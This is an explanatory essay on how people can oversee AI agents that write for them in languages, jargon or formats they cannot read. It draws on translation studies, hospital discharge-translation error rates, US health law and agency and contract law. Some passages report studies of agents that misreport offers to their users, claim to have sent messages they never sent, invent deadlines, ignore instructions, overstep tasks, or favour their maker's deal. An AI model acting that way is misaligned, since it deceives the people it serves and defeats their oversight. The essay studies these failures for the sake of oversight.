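# Overseeing an AI agent that speaks for you in a language, jargon or format you cannot read

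## What it means to speak through an agent you cannot read

An agent speaks or acts in the name of a principal, which can be a person or an organisation. For most of history, agents were people, such as lawyers, ambassadors and interpreters. Increasingly, they are AI systems that write letters, answer calls or negotiate prices. From here on, "agent" on its own means an AI system of this kind, and a person in that role is called a "human agent".

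Principals often delegate work because they lack the skill to do it, which also makes it hard for them to judge the result. Usually they can still read a message before it goes out and strike a sentence they dislike. They lose that safeguard when the message is in a form they cannot read.

Translation is the best-studied case. In *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět*, Zouhar and Bojar (2019) gave the name outbound translation to producing text in a foreign language that the writer knows too poorly to check. In their experiment, Czech speakers who knew no German had to ask questions in German, for instance to an IT help desk. Most people use machine translation to read foreign text, such as a web page, in their own language, where they can see whether the result makes sense. In outbound translation, the writer cannot tell whether the output says what they meant. Carpuat, Asscher and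 colleagues (2025) point out in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* that such a writer cannot correct the output. The writer still has to decide whether to send it.

A message written by an AI agent is harder to check than a translation. Someone could compare a translation with its original line by line. But an agent told to "sort out the deposit with the landlord" composes the message itself, so there is only that instruction, and whatever the principal had in mind, to check it against.

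The problem can come from a foreign language, specialist jargon or a technical format. The plainest case is a tenant in Osaka who knows no Japanese and has an agent write to the landlord about a broken heater. Jargon is a less obvious source. A homeowner in a dispute with a builder might let an agent write the letter accepting a partial refund, and the letter might include the words "in full and final settlement". The homeowner knows every word but may not know that the phrase gives up any further claim. With a technical format, a shop owner might ask an agent to keep search engines away from one private page of the shop's website. The agent writes the request into a small file that the search engines' software reads. If the line ends after the first slash in the page's address, the request covers the whole website.

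The tenant knows that they cannot read the letter, but the homeowner probably does not realize that they cannot read the jargon, so it is easier to be overconfident about jargon. The shop owner's file has no human reader who might write back to ask whether the owner meant what it says.

### Fluent text and faithful text

A translation's adequacy and fluency both matter here. Adequacy is how fully it keeps the meaning of its source, and fluency is how well it reads in its own language. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025), Flamich, Vilar and colleagues trace the distinction to a 1966 American review of machine translation, which used the words "fidelity" and "intelligibility".

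A text can be accurate without being fluent, or fluent without being accurate, and Flamich and colleagues explain why mathematically. They measure a system's accuracy by comparing its outputs with the source texts or with correct translations. For naturalness, their counterpart of fluency, they use N = −D(Q, R), where Q is the distribution of everything the system writes, R is the distribution of ordinary writing in the target language, and D is a distance that equals zero only when the two match. This formula includes no individual source text, so a useless "translator" that ignored its input and printed random passages of good Japanese would get a perfect score for naturalness.

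The tenant in Osaka therefore cannot infer from a letter's fluency that it conveys what they meant. Fluency can be judged from the letter alone, but judging adequacy requires comparing the letter with the message the tenant intended, which the tenant cannot do because they cannot read the letter.

Clumsy grammar once gave some warning that a translation might be wrong, because early systems struggled to write correct sentences at all. Flamich and colleagues find that accuracy and naturalness still improve together among weaker systems. Near the best attainable performance, however, they prove that, under their definitions, improving one means giving up some of the other. They give the example of the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", which specifies that the teacher is a woman. The translation "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but leaves that fact out, and adding it back to make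 "My female teacher is nice" sounds odd.

The losses are larger in less widely used languages. In tests reported in *Left Behind* (2026), language models were 16 percentage points less accurate in Mongolian than in English, at 62.5%, while their fluency in Mongolian was still 87.5%. Fluency had also fallen by nearly as much, so the paper's phrase "fluency illusion" is a little strong, but the Mongolian text still read well far more often than it was right. One model, Aya Expanse, frequently produced Kyrgyz when the task called for Kazakh, a related language. A principal who reads neither would not have noticed the mistake.

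Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) call the general pattern "fluent falsehood" in *ELR-1000*. They had six models translate recipes from ten languages of eastern India into English, and nearly all the models scored higher for fluency than for adequacy. In one translation, a curry of star fruit and fish became a dish of bamboo shoot and fish, though the English was good. For the hardest languages, the models made up different recipes altogether. The test is better evidence of what the failure looks like than of how common it is, because it covered only three recipes per language and the translations improved a good deal once the prompt included background on the language and sample translations.

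### What people do when they cannot judge

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on how ordinary people handle output they cannot check. It reports an experiment with 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. Of these, 63 knew no Spanish, 353 knew some and 36 knew it well. Each visitor helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, visitors saw one of her messages in Spanish with an English translation, rated the translation, picked which of two pictures matched the place she described, and rated their confidence in the choice. They then learned whether they were right.

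The translations were correct in the first and last rounds, but the researchers planted errors in the middle two. Each visitor saw only one type of error: awkward English that did not affect the choice of picture, a change of meaning that did not affect it, or a change of meaning that pointed to the wrong picture. In one message of the last type, the woman said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a picture of a floor. The translation, "Write letters and signs of many languages", fits the other picture, a wall of sticky notes, much better.

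Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed all three types of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the awkward English but missed both changes of meaning. Those with no Spanish noticed none of the errors, not even the awkward phrasing, which was detectable from the English alone. In the study's statistical model, misleading translations cut the odds of picking the right picture to roughly a ninth of the odds with a correct translation, and the visitors affected were those with some Spanish or none.

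Overconfidence does not explain this, since visitors who knew less Spanish were less sure of their choices, and no type of error measurably changed confidence. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who could not read both languages over-relied on the translations because they had no way to judge them and did not know what else to do. Visitors who had lost points to a misleading translation were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but this did not help those without good Spanish. A general warning to be careful with machine translation would probably have done little for these people, because they were already unsure.

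This was a low-stakes game with volunteers, and the visitors could read the output but not the source, which is the reverse of outbound translation. Unlike them, the tenant in Osaka can't tell clumsy output from good, but does know what the message ought to mean. That knowledge helps only if the tenant can get the message back in a readable language, usually through back-translation, which means translating the output back into the original language. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) found that showing users a back-translation made them more confident in the machine translation but did not improve its quality.

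Professionals also have few alternatives. For *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022), Deng, Mehandru and colleagues interviewed 20 American clinicians. One surgeon used Google Translate only for Spanish, where the surgeon could tell whether the output was correct. A family doctor described turning to Google Translate out of "sheer desperation", usually for rarer languages, when no interpreter was likely to come to the phone at six in the morning.

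### Error, weakness and disloyalty

An agent can fail its principal in three ways, and a check that catches one of them may miss the others.

An honest error is a mistake in a message that otherwise serves the principal. Deng and colleagues cite a test of Google Translate on hospital discharge instructions. One instruction told the patient to stop taking the kidney medicine until they had spoken to the kidney doctor, but the Chinese translation told them to keep taking it. Most of the translations in the test were acceptable. The remedy is to compare the message with what the principal meant, which doesn't require any suspicion of the agent.

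An agent's messages may all be accurate, polite and within instructions even when a better negotiator would have got a lower rent. The agents in *Mind or Message?* (2026) closed 96.2% of their negotiations in exchanges that looked competent, but they wasted about a fifth of the value available to the two sides. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) warns of significant losses for users whose agents face stronger ones. Proofreading cannot reveal this kind of weak performance, so the principal has to compare the result with some outside standard, such as what the neighbours pay.

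A disloyal agent serves someone else's interest, perhaps the other party's or that of the company that built it. Some signs of disloyalty have appeared in experiments. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations between agents. In some, an agent could consult its user (played by another AI model), who could not see the talks with the other side. The agents misbehaved toward their own users in 14.3% of negotiations. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Others claimed to have sent counteroffers they never sent, or pressed the user with an invented deadline.

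It is doubtful that this was disloyalty in the full sense. The misbehaviour did not correlate with how good a deal the agents got, and Pan and colleagues regard it as a failure mode more than a tactic. Either way, the agent's own report was useless for checking its behaviour. The user needed a reader with no tie to the agent or its maker to examine the actual messages.

### The Treaty of Wuchale

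These failures can be hard to tell apart even when the full text is available. In May 1889 Menelik II, the emperor of Ethiopia, signed a treaty of friendship with Italy at his camp in Wuchale. Count Pietro Antonelli negotiated for Italy, and Menelik had an interpreter, Yosef. Article 17, on Ethiopia's relations with other powers, made Italy a compulsory channel in the Italian version but an optional one in the Amharic. In the Italian, the emperor "consents to avail himself" of the Italian government for all such business. *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty* (Rubenson, 1964) translates the Amharic as "it shall be possible for him" to do so. In a closing article, the two sides declared that the versions agreed perfectly and had the same authority.

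That October, Italy notified the other powers of Article 17 and used it to claim Ethiopia as a protectorate, a state whose foreign affairs another state controls. In December Menelik, who knew nothing of the claim, wrote directly to Queen Victoria, Kaiser Wilhelm II and the French president. Early in 1890, before their answers reached him, he also questioned Antonelli. By Antonelli's own account, Menelik asked whether he had to use the Italian government out of friendship or out of obligation, and Antonelli replied that it was out of friendship.

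The British and German replies revealed the difference. Queen Victoria's letter quoted the Italian wording of the article, and the Kaiser's referred Menelik's wishes to the Italian government. By August 1890, about fifteen months after the signing, Menelik was protesting to King Umberto of Italy. "I have not made any treaty which obliges me to do so," he wrote, as quoted in TheCollector's *Treaty of Wuchale*. Diplomacy failed, and he repudiated the treaty in 1893. In March 1896 his army defeated the Italians at Adwa, and that October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

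Historians disagree about what kind of failure this was. Italy's envoy in 1890 tried to blame the interpreter alone. Rubenson clears Yosef and accuses Antonelli, who knew some Amharic and had worded the Italian draft himself, turning an earlier offer to act as the emperor's "postman" into a duty. Giglio (1965), in *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli*, answers that the two men orally agreed on an option and that Antonelli simply left his draft unchanged. On this reading, the blame lies with the Italian prime minister, Francesco Crispi, who later exploited the wording against Antonelli's advice. The same two sentences could have resulted from a mistranslation, a careless draft or a fraud. Whatever the cause, an independent reader of both languages would probably have caught the mismatch before Menelik signed.

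Menelik seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In his 1897 treaty with Britain, the two sides again described the English and Amharic texts as identical and equally official, but this time he added a letter, which survives in the British foreign ministry's copy, *Treaty between Great Britain and Ethiopia*. He wrote that he had no interpreter with him "who understands the English language well enough" to compare the two texts. He enclosed a French translation and proposed that it settle any later misunderstanding, and the British envoy accepted.

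A principal with an AI agent faces the same kind of choice before a message goes out, along with several related ones. The principal has to judge how much harm a wrong message could do, limit what the agent may say or promise, and choose a check to run before sending. If no check the principal can run alone is good enough, someone who can read the message has to look at it. In a live conversation there is no draft to hold back, so the principal must decide beforehand when the agent has to stop and ask. Afterwards, the principal has to decide how much of the record an expert should read and what to do if the expert finds a mistake.

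## Deciding which messages need an expert reader

Few principals can afford to have an expert read everything their agent writes. They need to pick out the messages with a real risk of a critical error, one that could cause serious harm or bind the principal to something unintended. The choice depends on how likely such an error is, how much harm it would do, and whether anyone could undo it in time.

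### A way to sort messages

The easiest place to start is the harm a mistake could do. A principal who can't read a message can't easily guess whether it contains a mistake, but usually knows what it is about. The tenant in Osaka can imagine the worst plausible mistakes in the letter, such as a changed figure, a missing "not" or a question turned into a promise. If the worst result would be an afternoon wasted waiting for the repairer, the letter can go out without an expert reader. The decision needs more thought if the tenant could lose money, a legal right or the flat.

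Whether a message needs an expert reader depends on what it could do, which may be more than the principal intends. The homeowner who accepted a partial refund probably thought the letter was a formality. It is safer to treat any message that accepts, promises, admits or cancels something as capable of serious harm, at least until the principal has limited what the agent may say.

A mistake is reversible only if somebody notices it in time to correct it. People usually notice a wrong appointment time when they read the reply, but they may not notice a wrong dose until after the patient has taken it. Menelik discovered the mismatch in his treaty too late to fix it through diplomacy.

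The chance of an error comes last because it is the hardest to estimate. It is higher for long messages and those with technical terms or abbreviations, but it depends most on the language. If a message could do serious and permanent harm, the principal should find an expert reader even when the agent seems reliable, but a message that could do only minor, correctable harm can go without one. For messages in between, a rough calculation is worth doing.

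| Message | Worst plausible result | Can anyone undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking when the repairer will come | A wasted afternoon | Yes, with another message | Send it |
| Describing the broken heater | The wrong repair and some cold nights | Yes, at some cost | Estimate what a review is worth |
| Giving notice on the flat | Losing the flat | Perhaps not | Expert reader |
| Accepting the builder's refund | Losing any further claim | Probably not | Expert reader |
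| Telling a patient which medicines to stop | Serious illness | Often not | Expert reader |

### How much the language matters

Some of the best evidence on error rates comes from hospital discharge instructions. The hospital is the principal here, and its staff often cannot read the patient's language. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional and AI translations, in four languages, of 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024. The researchers divided the translations into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words, and other professional translators scored each section without knowing whether a person or the AI had produced it.

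An error counted as "clinically impactful" if it could delay or impair a patient's care or harm the patient. One instruction was for the family to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach, before each feed. The translation had "test tube" instead. Another translation left out the direction to take rescue medicine when symptoms got worse. A warning about "changes in sensation" after surgery became one about "changes in poetry".

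The table gives the share of sections, and of whole instruction sets, with at least one such error.

| Language | Sections: AI | Sections: professional | Whole sets: AI | Whole sets: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Different people scored each language, so a strict Chinese scorer might explain some of the difference between Chinese and Spanish. The gap between AI and professionals within one language is more reliable, because the same person scored both versions of each instruction. Measured by section, that gap was zero in Spanish, 27 percentage points in Vietnamese, 32 in Chinese and 79 in Somali.

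Longer messages are more likely to contain an error, as the columns for whole sets show. If each section has a chance p of containing an error, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n sections is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 7% per section, that is about 52% for a message of ten sections. The formula can overstate the risk because real errors tend to cluster. In the professional Spanish translations, the ten faulty sections came from only four sets of instructions.

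The AI system was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural machine translation system built only to translate. The hospital also tried a large language model, the more general kind of system behind chatbots and most agents. Its language staff preferred the dedicated translator after a trial on two instructions per language, and its informatics leaders feared that a language model would make things up. The Seattle percentages therefore may not apply to an agent built on a language model.

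A language model has done very well at translating medical instructions, at least into Spanish. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 100 instructions that a Boston emergency department had given patients in the second half of 2024. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters gave the translations an average of 4.9 out of 5. They flagged only one, for translating "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*, which the team then decided was acceptable. The study did not compare the translations with professional ones. The team had also refined its prompt on other instructions from the same department, so a principal who types a casual request into a chatbot may get worse results.

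Results in other languages are less consistent. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Each tool translated four short instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Copilot and Google Translate made potentially harmful errors in Albanian and Portuguese, some in abbreviations. ChatGPT-4 made none, but twelve translations are too few to show that it was safe.

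No tool made a harmful error in Vietnamese, which is surprising given the 41% in Seattle. But Wu and colleagues used different systems and a different scoring scheme, and their texts were much shorter than many of the real instructions in Seattle. An error rate depends on the system, the kind of text and the judge as much as on the language.

Other tests still point to large differences between languages. Wu and colleagues cite one in which Google Translate's accuracy ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian, with Korean and Chinese at about 82%. A 2026 review, *Beyond translation*, describes a test in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, ChatGPT-4 got about 89% right and Google Translate about 80%.

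All these systems were more than a year old by the end of 2026. Agents now run on much stronger models, which probably make fewer errors, but comparable tests on medical instructions have not yet covered them. The Mongolian results in *Left Behind*, from 2026, suggest that the gap between languages has not closed. The published rates are therefore most useful for identifying the languages in which errors are more likely.

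### What a review is worth

The average saving from a review is p × L × c, where p is the chance of a serious error, L is what the error would cost, and c is the share of such errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose a letter has a 2% chance of a serious error, the error would cost $5,000, and a reviewer catches 90% of such errors. The review then saves 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.9 = $90 on average, so it is worth buying at $40. If the chance of an error is only 0.2%, the same review saves $9 on average and is not worth $40.

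The break-even point is a chance of about 0.9%, or one letter in roughly 110. A principal therefore only needs a rough idea of whether the chance is above or below one in a hundred, but even that is hard to establish. In the end, the Boston reviewers judged none of 100 translations unacceptable. A system that made a serious error 0.2% of the time would produce that result in about 82% of tests of that size, but a system with a 2% rate would also do so in about 13% of them. Few principals could run even that test, so it makes sense to ignore the estimate when the harm would be serious and permanent. An organisation that audits a sample of its agent's messages can build a better estimate over time.

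The share of errors a reviewer will catch is also uncertain. In Seattle, professional translations had errors in 7% to 20% of sections, so an expert reader will not catch everything. If the reviewer catches only 45% of serious errors, the value of the review falls from $90 to $45, barely more than it costs.

The calculation also depends on whether an error can be corrected in time and on how much delay the review causes. If there is a 60% chance that somebody would spot the error and correct it at no cost before it did any harm, the value of the review falls from $90 to $36, which is less than the $40 it costs. If the tenant with the broken heater spends $60 on a hotel while the reviewer reads the letter, the cost of the review rises to $100.

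Repetition strengthens the case for review, because a mistake in a standard text can harm people each time the hospital hands it out. Of the 34 instructions in the Seattle study, 27 consisted entirely of standard text. If a text has a 0.2% chance of an error, a $40 review saves $9 on average when one patient receives the text and $180 when twenty do.

An average can also mislead someone who could not absorb the loss. A tenant with $6,000 in savings might sensibly pay $40 to reduce even a small chance of losing $5,000, much as people buy insurance. The estimated loss has to include harm to other people. When a hospital sends a patient home with a bad translation, the patient suffers most of the harm, so a hospital that counted only its own losses would review too few translations.

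### The American rule for health care

In American health care, the law makes part of this decision for the principal. The rule, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), falls under Section 1557, the anti-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act of 2010. It requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language" (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*).

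Any one of these conditions is enough, and *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that many health documents are likely to meet at least one. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) says that Section 1557 covers nearly every organisation in the health care system. It also lists the documents that must carry a notice offering free language help, including consent forms, discharge papers, bills and letters denying a benefit. That list serves a different part of the regulation, but it would be a good first draft of a hospital's list of high-risk documents.

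The Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (2024) explained its reading of the rule in *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*. An employee who only describes themselves as fluent does not qualify as a translator. In an emergency, staff may use a machine translation at once, but a qualified translator must check it "as soon as practicable". Where the rule requires no review, staff should warn patients that the translation may contain errors. Such a warning may not help much, judging by Xiao and colleagues' experiment with museum visitors.

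The rule's review requirement depends on the potential harm and the difficulty of the text, but not on the language or the translation system, so a hospital must have a critical Spanish text reviewed just as it would a Somali one. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reported that when HHS proposed the rule in 2022, it argued that every study it had reviewed showed error rates too high for use in health settings. That claim is consistent with the Somali results but hard to reconcile with the newer Spanish ones. A rule that varied by language would save money on Spanish, but somebody would have to keep testing each system in each language, and a hospital might assume that a tool that worked in Spanish would work in Somali.

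The wording fits an AI agent less well than it does a translation tool, because it refers to an "underlying text" and "source documents", and an agent that writes to a patient directly in Somali may have neither. Nguyen notes that lawmakers did not write these rules with generative AI in mind. A cautious hospital would have the agent draft in English first, which would also let the reviewer compare the message with the English draft.

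The translation rule survived two related legal changes. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. The translation rule is not among the affected provisions listed in the Federal Register notice (2026), and the rest of the regulations remain in force. HHS added in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination, which include language. In July 2026, HHS stopped treating unintentional discrimination as a violation of its regulations under Title VI, an older civil rights law that also covers organisations receiving federal money. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, explains that this change affects only Title VI.

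State laws mostly require disclosure. According to Nguyen, Texas requires health providers to disclose their use of AI in care, and California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed. Under a stricter California bill, AB 1242, unreviewed AI output would not count as a translation in the state's health and human services agency. The bill had not become law by mid-August 2026, and a Senate committee held it on August 13, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1242* page. Another bill would have required health insurers to use qualified translators, but the governor vetoed it after it passed both houses, according to GovBuddy's *AB 843* page.

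### When review means no translation at all

The most serious objection to compulsory review is that patients may get nothing they can read. Martos and colleagues report that hospitals can sometimes obtain a professional translation in 90 to 120 minutes but more often wait several days, by which time the patient has gone home. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received their discharge instructions in it. Some clinicians use Google Translate on their own, and Carreras Tartak and colleagues point out that hospitals then have no way to audit what patients receive. A strict rule may therefore lead to more translation that hospitals can't check. The regulation requires language help to be both "accurate and timely", and a hospital with one Somali translator may not manage both.

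The strength of the objection depends on what the patient would get instead. A Spanish speaker who would otherwise go home with a page of English is probably better off with an unreviewed translation, if the system makes no more errors than a professional translator. A Somali translation, with serious faults in nine sections out of ten, could be worse than the English page because the patient might act on it. A phone call with an interpreter would be safer. Martos and colleagues also caution hospitals not to assume they know how families weigh quality against speed.

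A hospital can avoid some of the delay by having its standard texts translated in advance, so that only the personal notes need review on the day. It could also send a translation at once and correct it later, although HHS allows this for critical texts only in emergencies. A later correction can still help with a follow-up appointment in two weeks, but it would come too late for a dose the patient takes tonight.

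A private principal, such as a tenant writing to a landlord, has more freedom because the American rule does not apply. The tenant can have the agent immediately send a short reply that thanks the landlord and promises an answer by Friday, then hold the letter accepting or refusing the offer until someone who can read it has checked it.

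## Limiting what the agent may say, and knowing when its words bind you

Even a short holding reply makes a promise, and the landlord may expect the tenant to keep it. A principal (here, the tenant) can control these promises with a mandate, a set of written limits on what the agent may say, reveal, promise or accept. But the mandate is private, and whether a message binds the tenant usually depends on what the landlord saw and could reasonably believe. A limit therefore works best when the landlord knows about it too.

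### What a human agent owes, and what software cannot

A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked, plus whatever the agent can reasonably take to be part of the job. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent who must send a document overnight for at most $100. The agent may choose a courier at $95 over the post at $75, because the principal named neither. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may owe the principal the extra $50.

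Apparent authority comes from what the principal leads other people to believe. Suppose a landlord lets a manager sign leases for years and then privately tells the manager to stop. A new tenant who signs with the manager the next day can normally hold the landlord to the lease, but not if the landlord had written to tell the tenant that the manager no longer had that power.

A human agent also owes the principal duties. Loyalty means acting only for the principal's benefit, obedience means following lawful instructions, and confidentiality means keeping the principal's secrets. Candour means telling the principal what they would want to know about the work, and diligence means doing that work with reasonable care and skill. An agent who breaks these duties may have to pay compensation or, in serious cases, face prosecution. Riedl and Desai point out that software faces no such penalties.

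A principal can still want all five from software but has to get them by other means. Instructions and technical limits can stand in for obedience, and testing can stand in for diligence. Confidentiality depends on which files the agent can open and what its provider does with them. This matters particularly to lawyers, because a British tribunal observed that uploading confidential documents to "open source" AI tools waives client confidentiality and legal privilege, according to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal observes that uploading confidential documents into open source AI tools*.

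Loyalty and candour are harder to replace. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and pays $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty, but here the user's only possible claim is against the company, and its success depends on the company's terms and local law.

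### When the agent's words bind the principal

The best-known case about a chatbot's promises is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. A page on the airline's website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew at full price, and the airline refused a refund.

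Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The chatbot's reply had linked to the correct page, but Rivers found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the difference in fares.

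Moffatt won a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss. Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling a service to a consumer. It told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might defend such a claim better. Testing would not help much if the chatbot had made an offer that the customer accepted, because taking care is generally no defence to breach of contract.

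American law has dealt with contracts made by machines for more than 25 years. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Massachusetts's version, the General Court's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms. Federal law also upholds such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The uniform act lets people undo some mistakes, but only those they make themselves when dealing with someone else's system. A principal whose own agent makes a mistake has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom helps unless the other side had reason to notice the error.

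Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) is more direct. A contract binds the party who used an electronic agent whether or not that party reviewed the terms, but it binds the other party only if a person on that side could review the terms first.

In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. Article 7 therefore attributes their actions to whoever uses them, even when the result is unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Under that exception, the tenant and the landlord could agree that the agent's messages change the lease only after the tenant confirms them.

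The optional Article 8 in UNCITRAL's text gives the user limited protection. The other side cannot rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose the tenant pays ¥85,000 a month and the agent offers ¥850,000. The landlord should realise that something has gone wrong. If the agent offers ¥88,000, the landlord has no reason to suspect a mistake and can probably hold the tenant to the offer. The protection may also shrink as people learn how AI systems fail, because a user can hardly call a well-known kind of error unexpected.

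The Model Law has no force in a country that has not enacted it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes an effort to help Commonwealth countries enact it. Japanese law would normally govern the flat in Osaka.

### Signing a document you cannot read

Long before AI, courts often held people to contracts they had not read. In the English case of *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner had signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print. When the machine did not work, the court held her to the small print, which excluded her claim. In *Paper Express v. Pfankuch* (1992), an Illinois company had bought a machine under a contract that incorporated a German trade association's standard terms. A US appeals court enforced a clause in those terms that sent disputes to a court in Germany, even though the terms were in German.

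The usual justification for holding people to documents they signed but couldn't read is that the other side relies on the signature and cannot see what the signer understood. Someone who can't read a document can ask for help before signing it.

The main exceptions are fraud and misrepresentation. If the landlord describes a form as a repair request when it also ends the lease, the tenant can usually escape it. English law also has a plea called *non est factum* ("it is not my deed"), for people who, without being careless, sign something fundamentally different from what they thought they were signing. An illiterate man used it successfully in 1582 after somebody misdescribed a deed to him, but it rarely succeeds now. In 1970 the House of Lords refused it to a 78-year-old widow who had signed away her house without her glasses on. Some consumer laws give more protection. In California,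 a business that negotiates certain contracts in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean, including many home leases, must provide a translation before the customer signs. If it doesn't, the customer may cancel.

These exceptions are a poor fit for an AI agent's mistakes. If the tenant's own agent misdescribes the form, the landlord has not misled anyone, and a tenant who relied on the agent alone may look careless.

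### The letter in AA v SOSHD

A document for a court can also damage the credibility of whoever files it. In *AA v SOSHD*, the barrister Lee (2026) describes a decision of 5 October 2026 by the First-tier Tribunal, which hears British immigration appeals. A witness, YR, had written a letter supporting a man's claim for protection and describing their political activities together in Egypt. Judge CJ Williams noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format".

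YR had already told the judge that his daughter had translated the letter. He now explained that he had written it in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it into English and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge called it "unfortunate" that the tribunal, rather than the solicitors who filed the letter, had noticed the sentence. The judgment does not settle whether AI translation weakens evidence, because the government's representative did not argue that it does.

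The solicitors could have caught the sentence without knowing any Arabic. In outbound translation, a leftover like this could be in the foreign language, and the principal would probably miss it. The daughter's comparison was a better check on the meaning, but the sentence still reached the tribunal. A principal who asks someone to compare two versions should also ask them to look for anything the translation added.

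Rose (2026) reports in *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* that the Upper Tribunal is concerned AI-generated documents could undermine the whole appeal system. Anyone who files an AI translation would do well to keep the original and say from the start who translated and checked it.

### How agents depart from their instructions

A mandate only helps if the agent follows it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit forums and used a language model to find complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. They sorted 6,623 complaints into 23 categories. Of these complaints, 13.0% were about agents ignoring an explicit instruction, 10.3% about reporting actions they never took, 7.5% about going beyond the task, 4.2% about taking a consequential step without asking, and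 2.5% about exposing private information.

These figures do not measure how often agents fail, because many of the posts came from programmers and people tend to write about memorable failures. The ranking on Reddit did not correlate with what 73 experienced users said had happened to them.

In the survey of those users, the failures they rated as more serious tended to be the ones they expected to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. They rated both acting without permission and falsely reporting completed work as serious and hard to notice. A principal who cannot read the agent's messages will presumably notice even fewer failures.

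Participants most often proposed changing the agent's instructions, at 36% of suggestions. This is easy, but an agent that ignored the first instruction may ignore the second, and agents in simulated negotiations sometimes exceed their spending limits. Technical restrictions are more dependable. For example, an agent without the tenant's bank details cannot reveal them, and one that can only save drafts cannot send anything.

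### Choosing the limits

The safest sentences for an agent to use are ones an expert has already read. A principal can pay a translator once for a few sentences that will come up repeatedly, then use a simple program to check that the agent copied them exactly. But fixed sentences make letters stiff and can't answer unexpected questions, so they suit notices, refusals and acceptances better than descriptions of a fault.

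Fixing the numbers and dates has fewer drawbacks, and the principal can check them without knowing the language. The mandate has to specify their format, because a Japanese letter might otherwise write ¥85,000 as 8万5千円 and 2026 as year 8 of the Reiwa era. The recipient may find plain digits slightly unusual but will understand them. The agent may also need permission to repeat figures from the other side's messages, or it won't be able to discuss them.

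A glossary sets the translation of important words. In Japan, for example, a tenant may pay both a *shikikin*, a refundable deposit, and a *reikin*, which the landlord keeps. An agent that confuses them could ask for the wrong money back. The glossary should be short, because someone who knows both languages has to write it, and a translation that is right in one sentence may be wrong in another.

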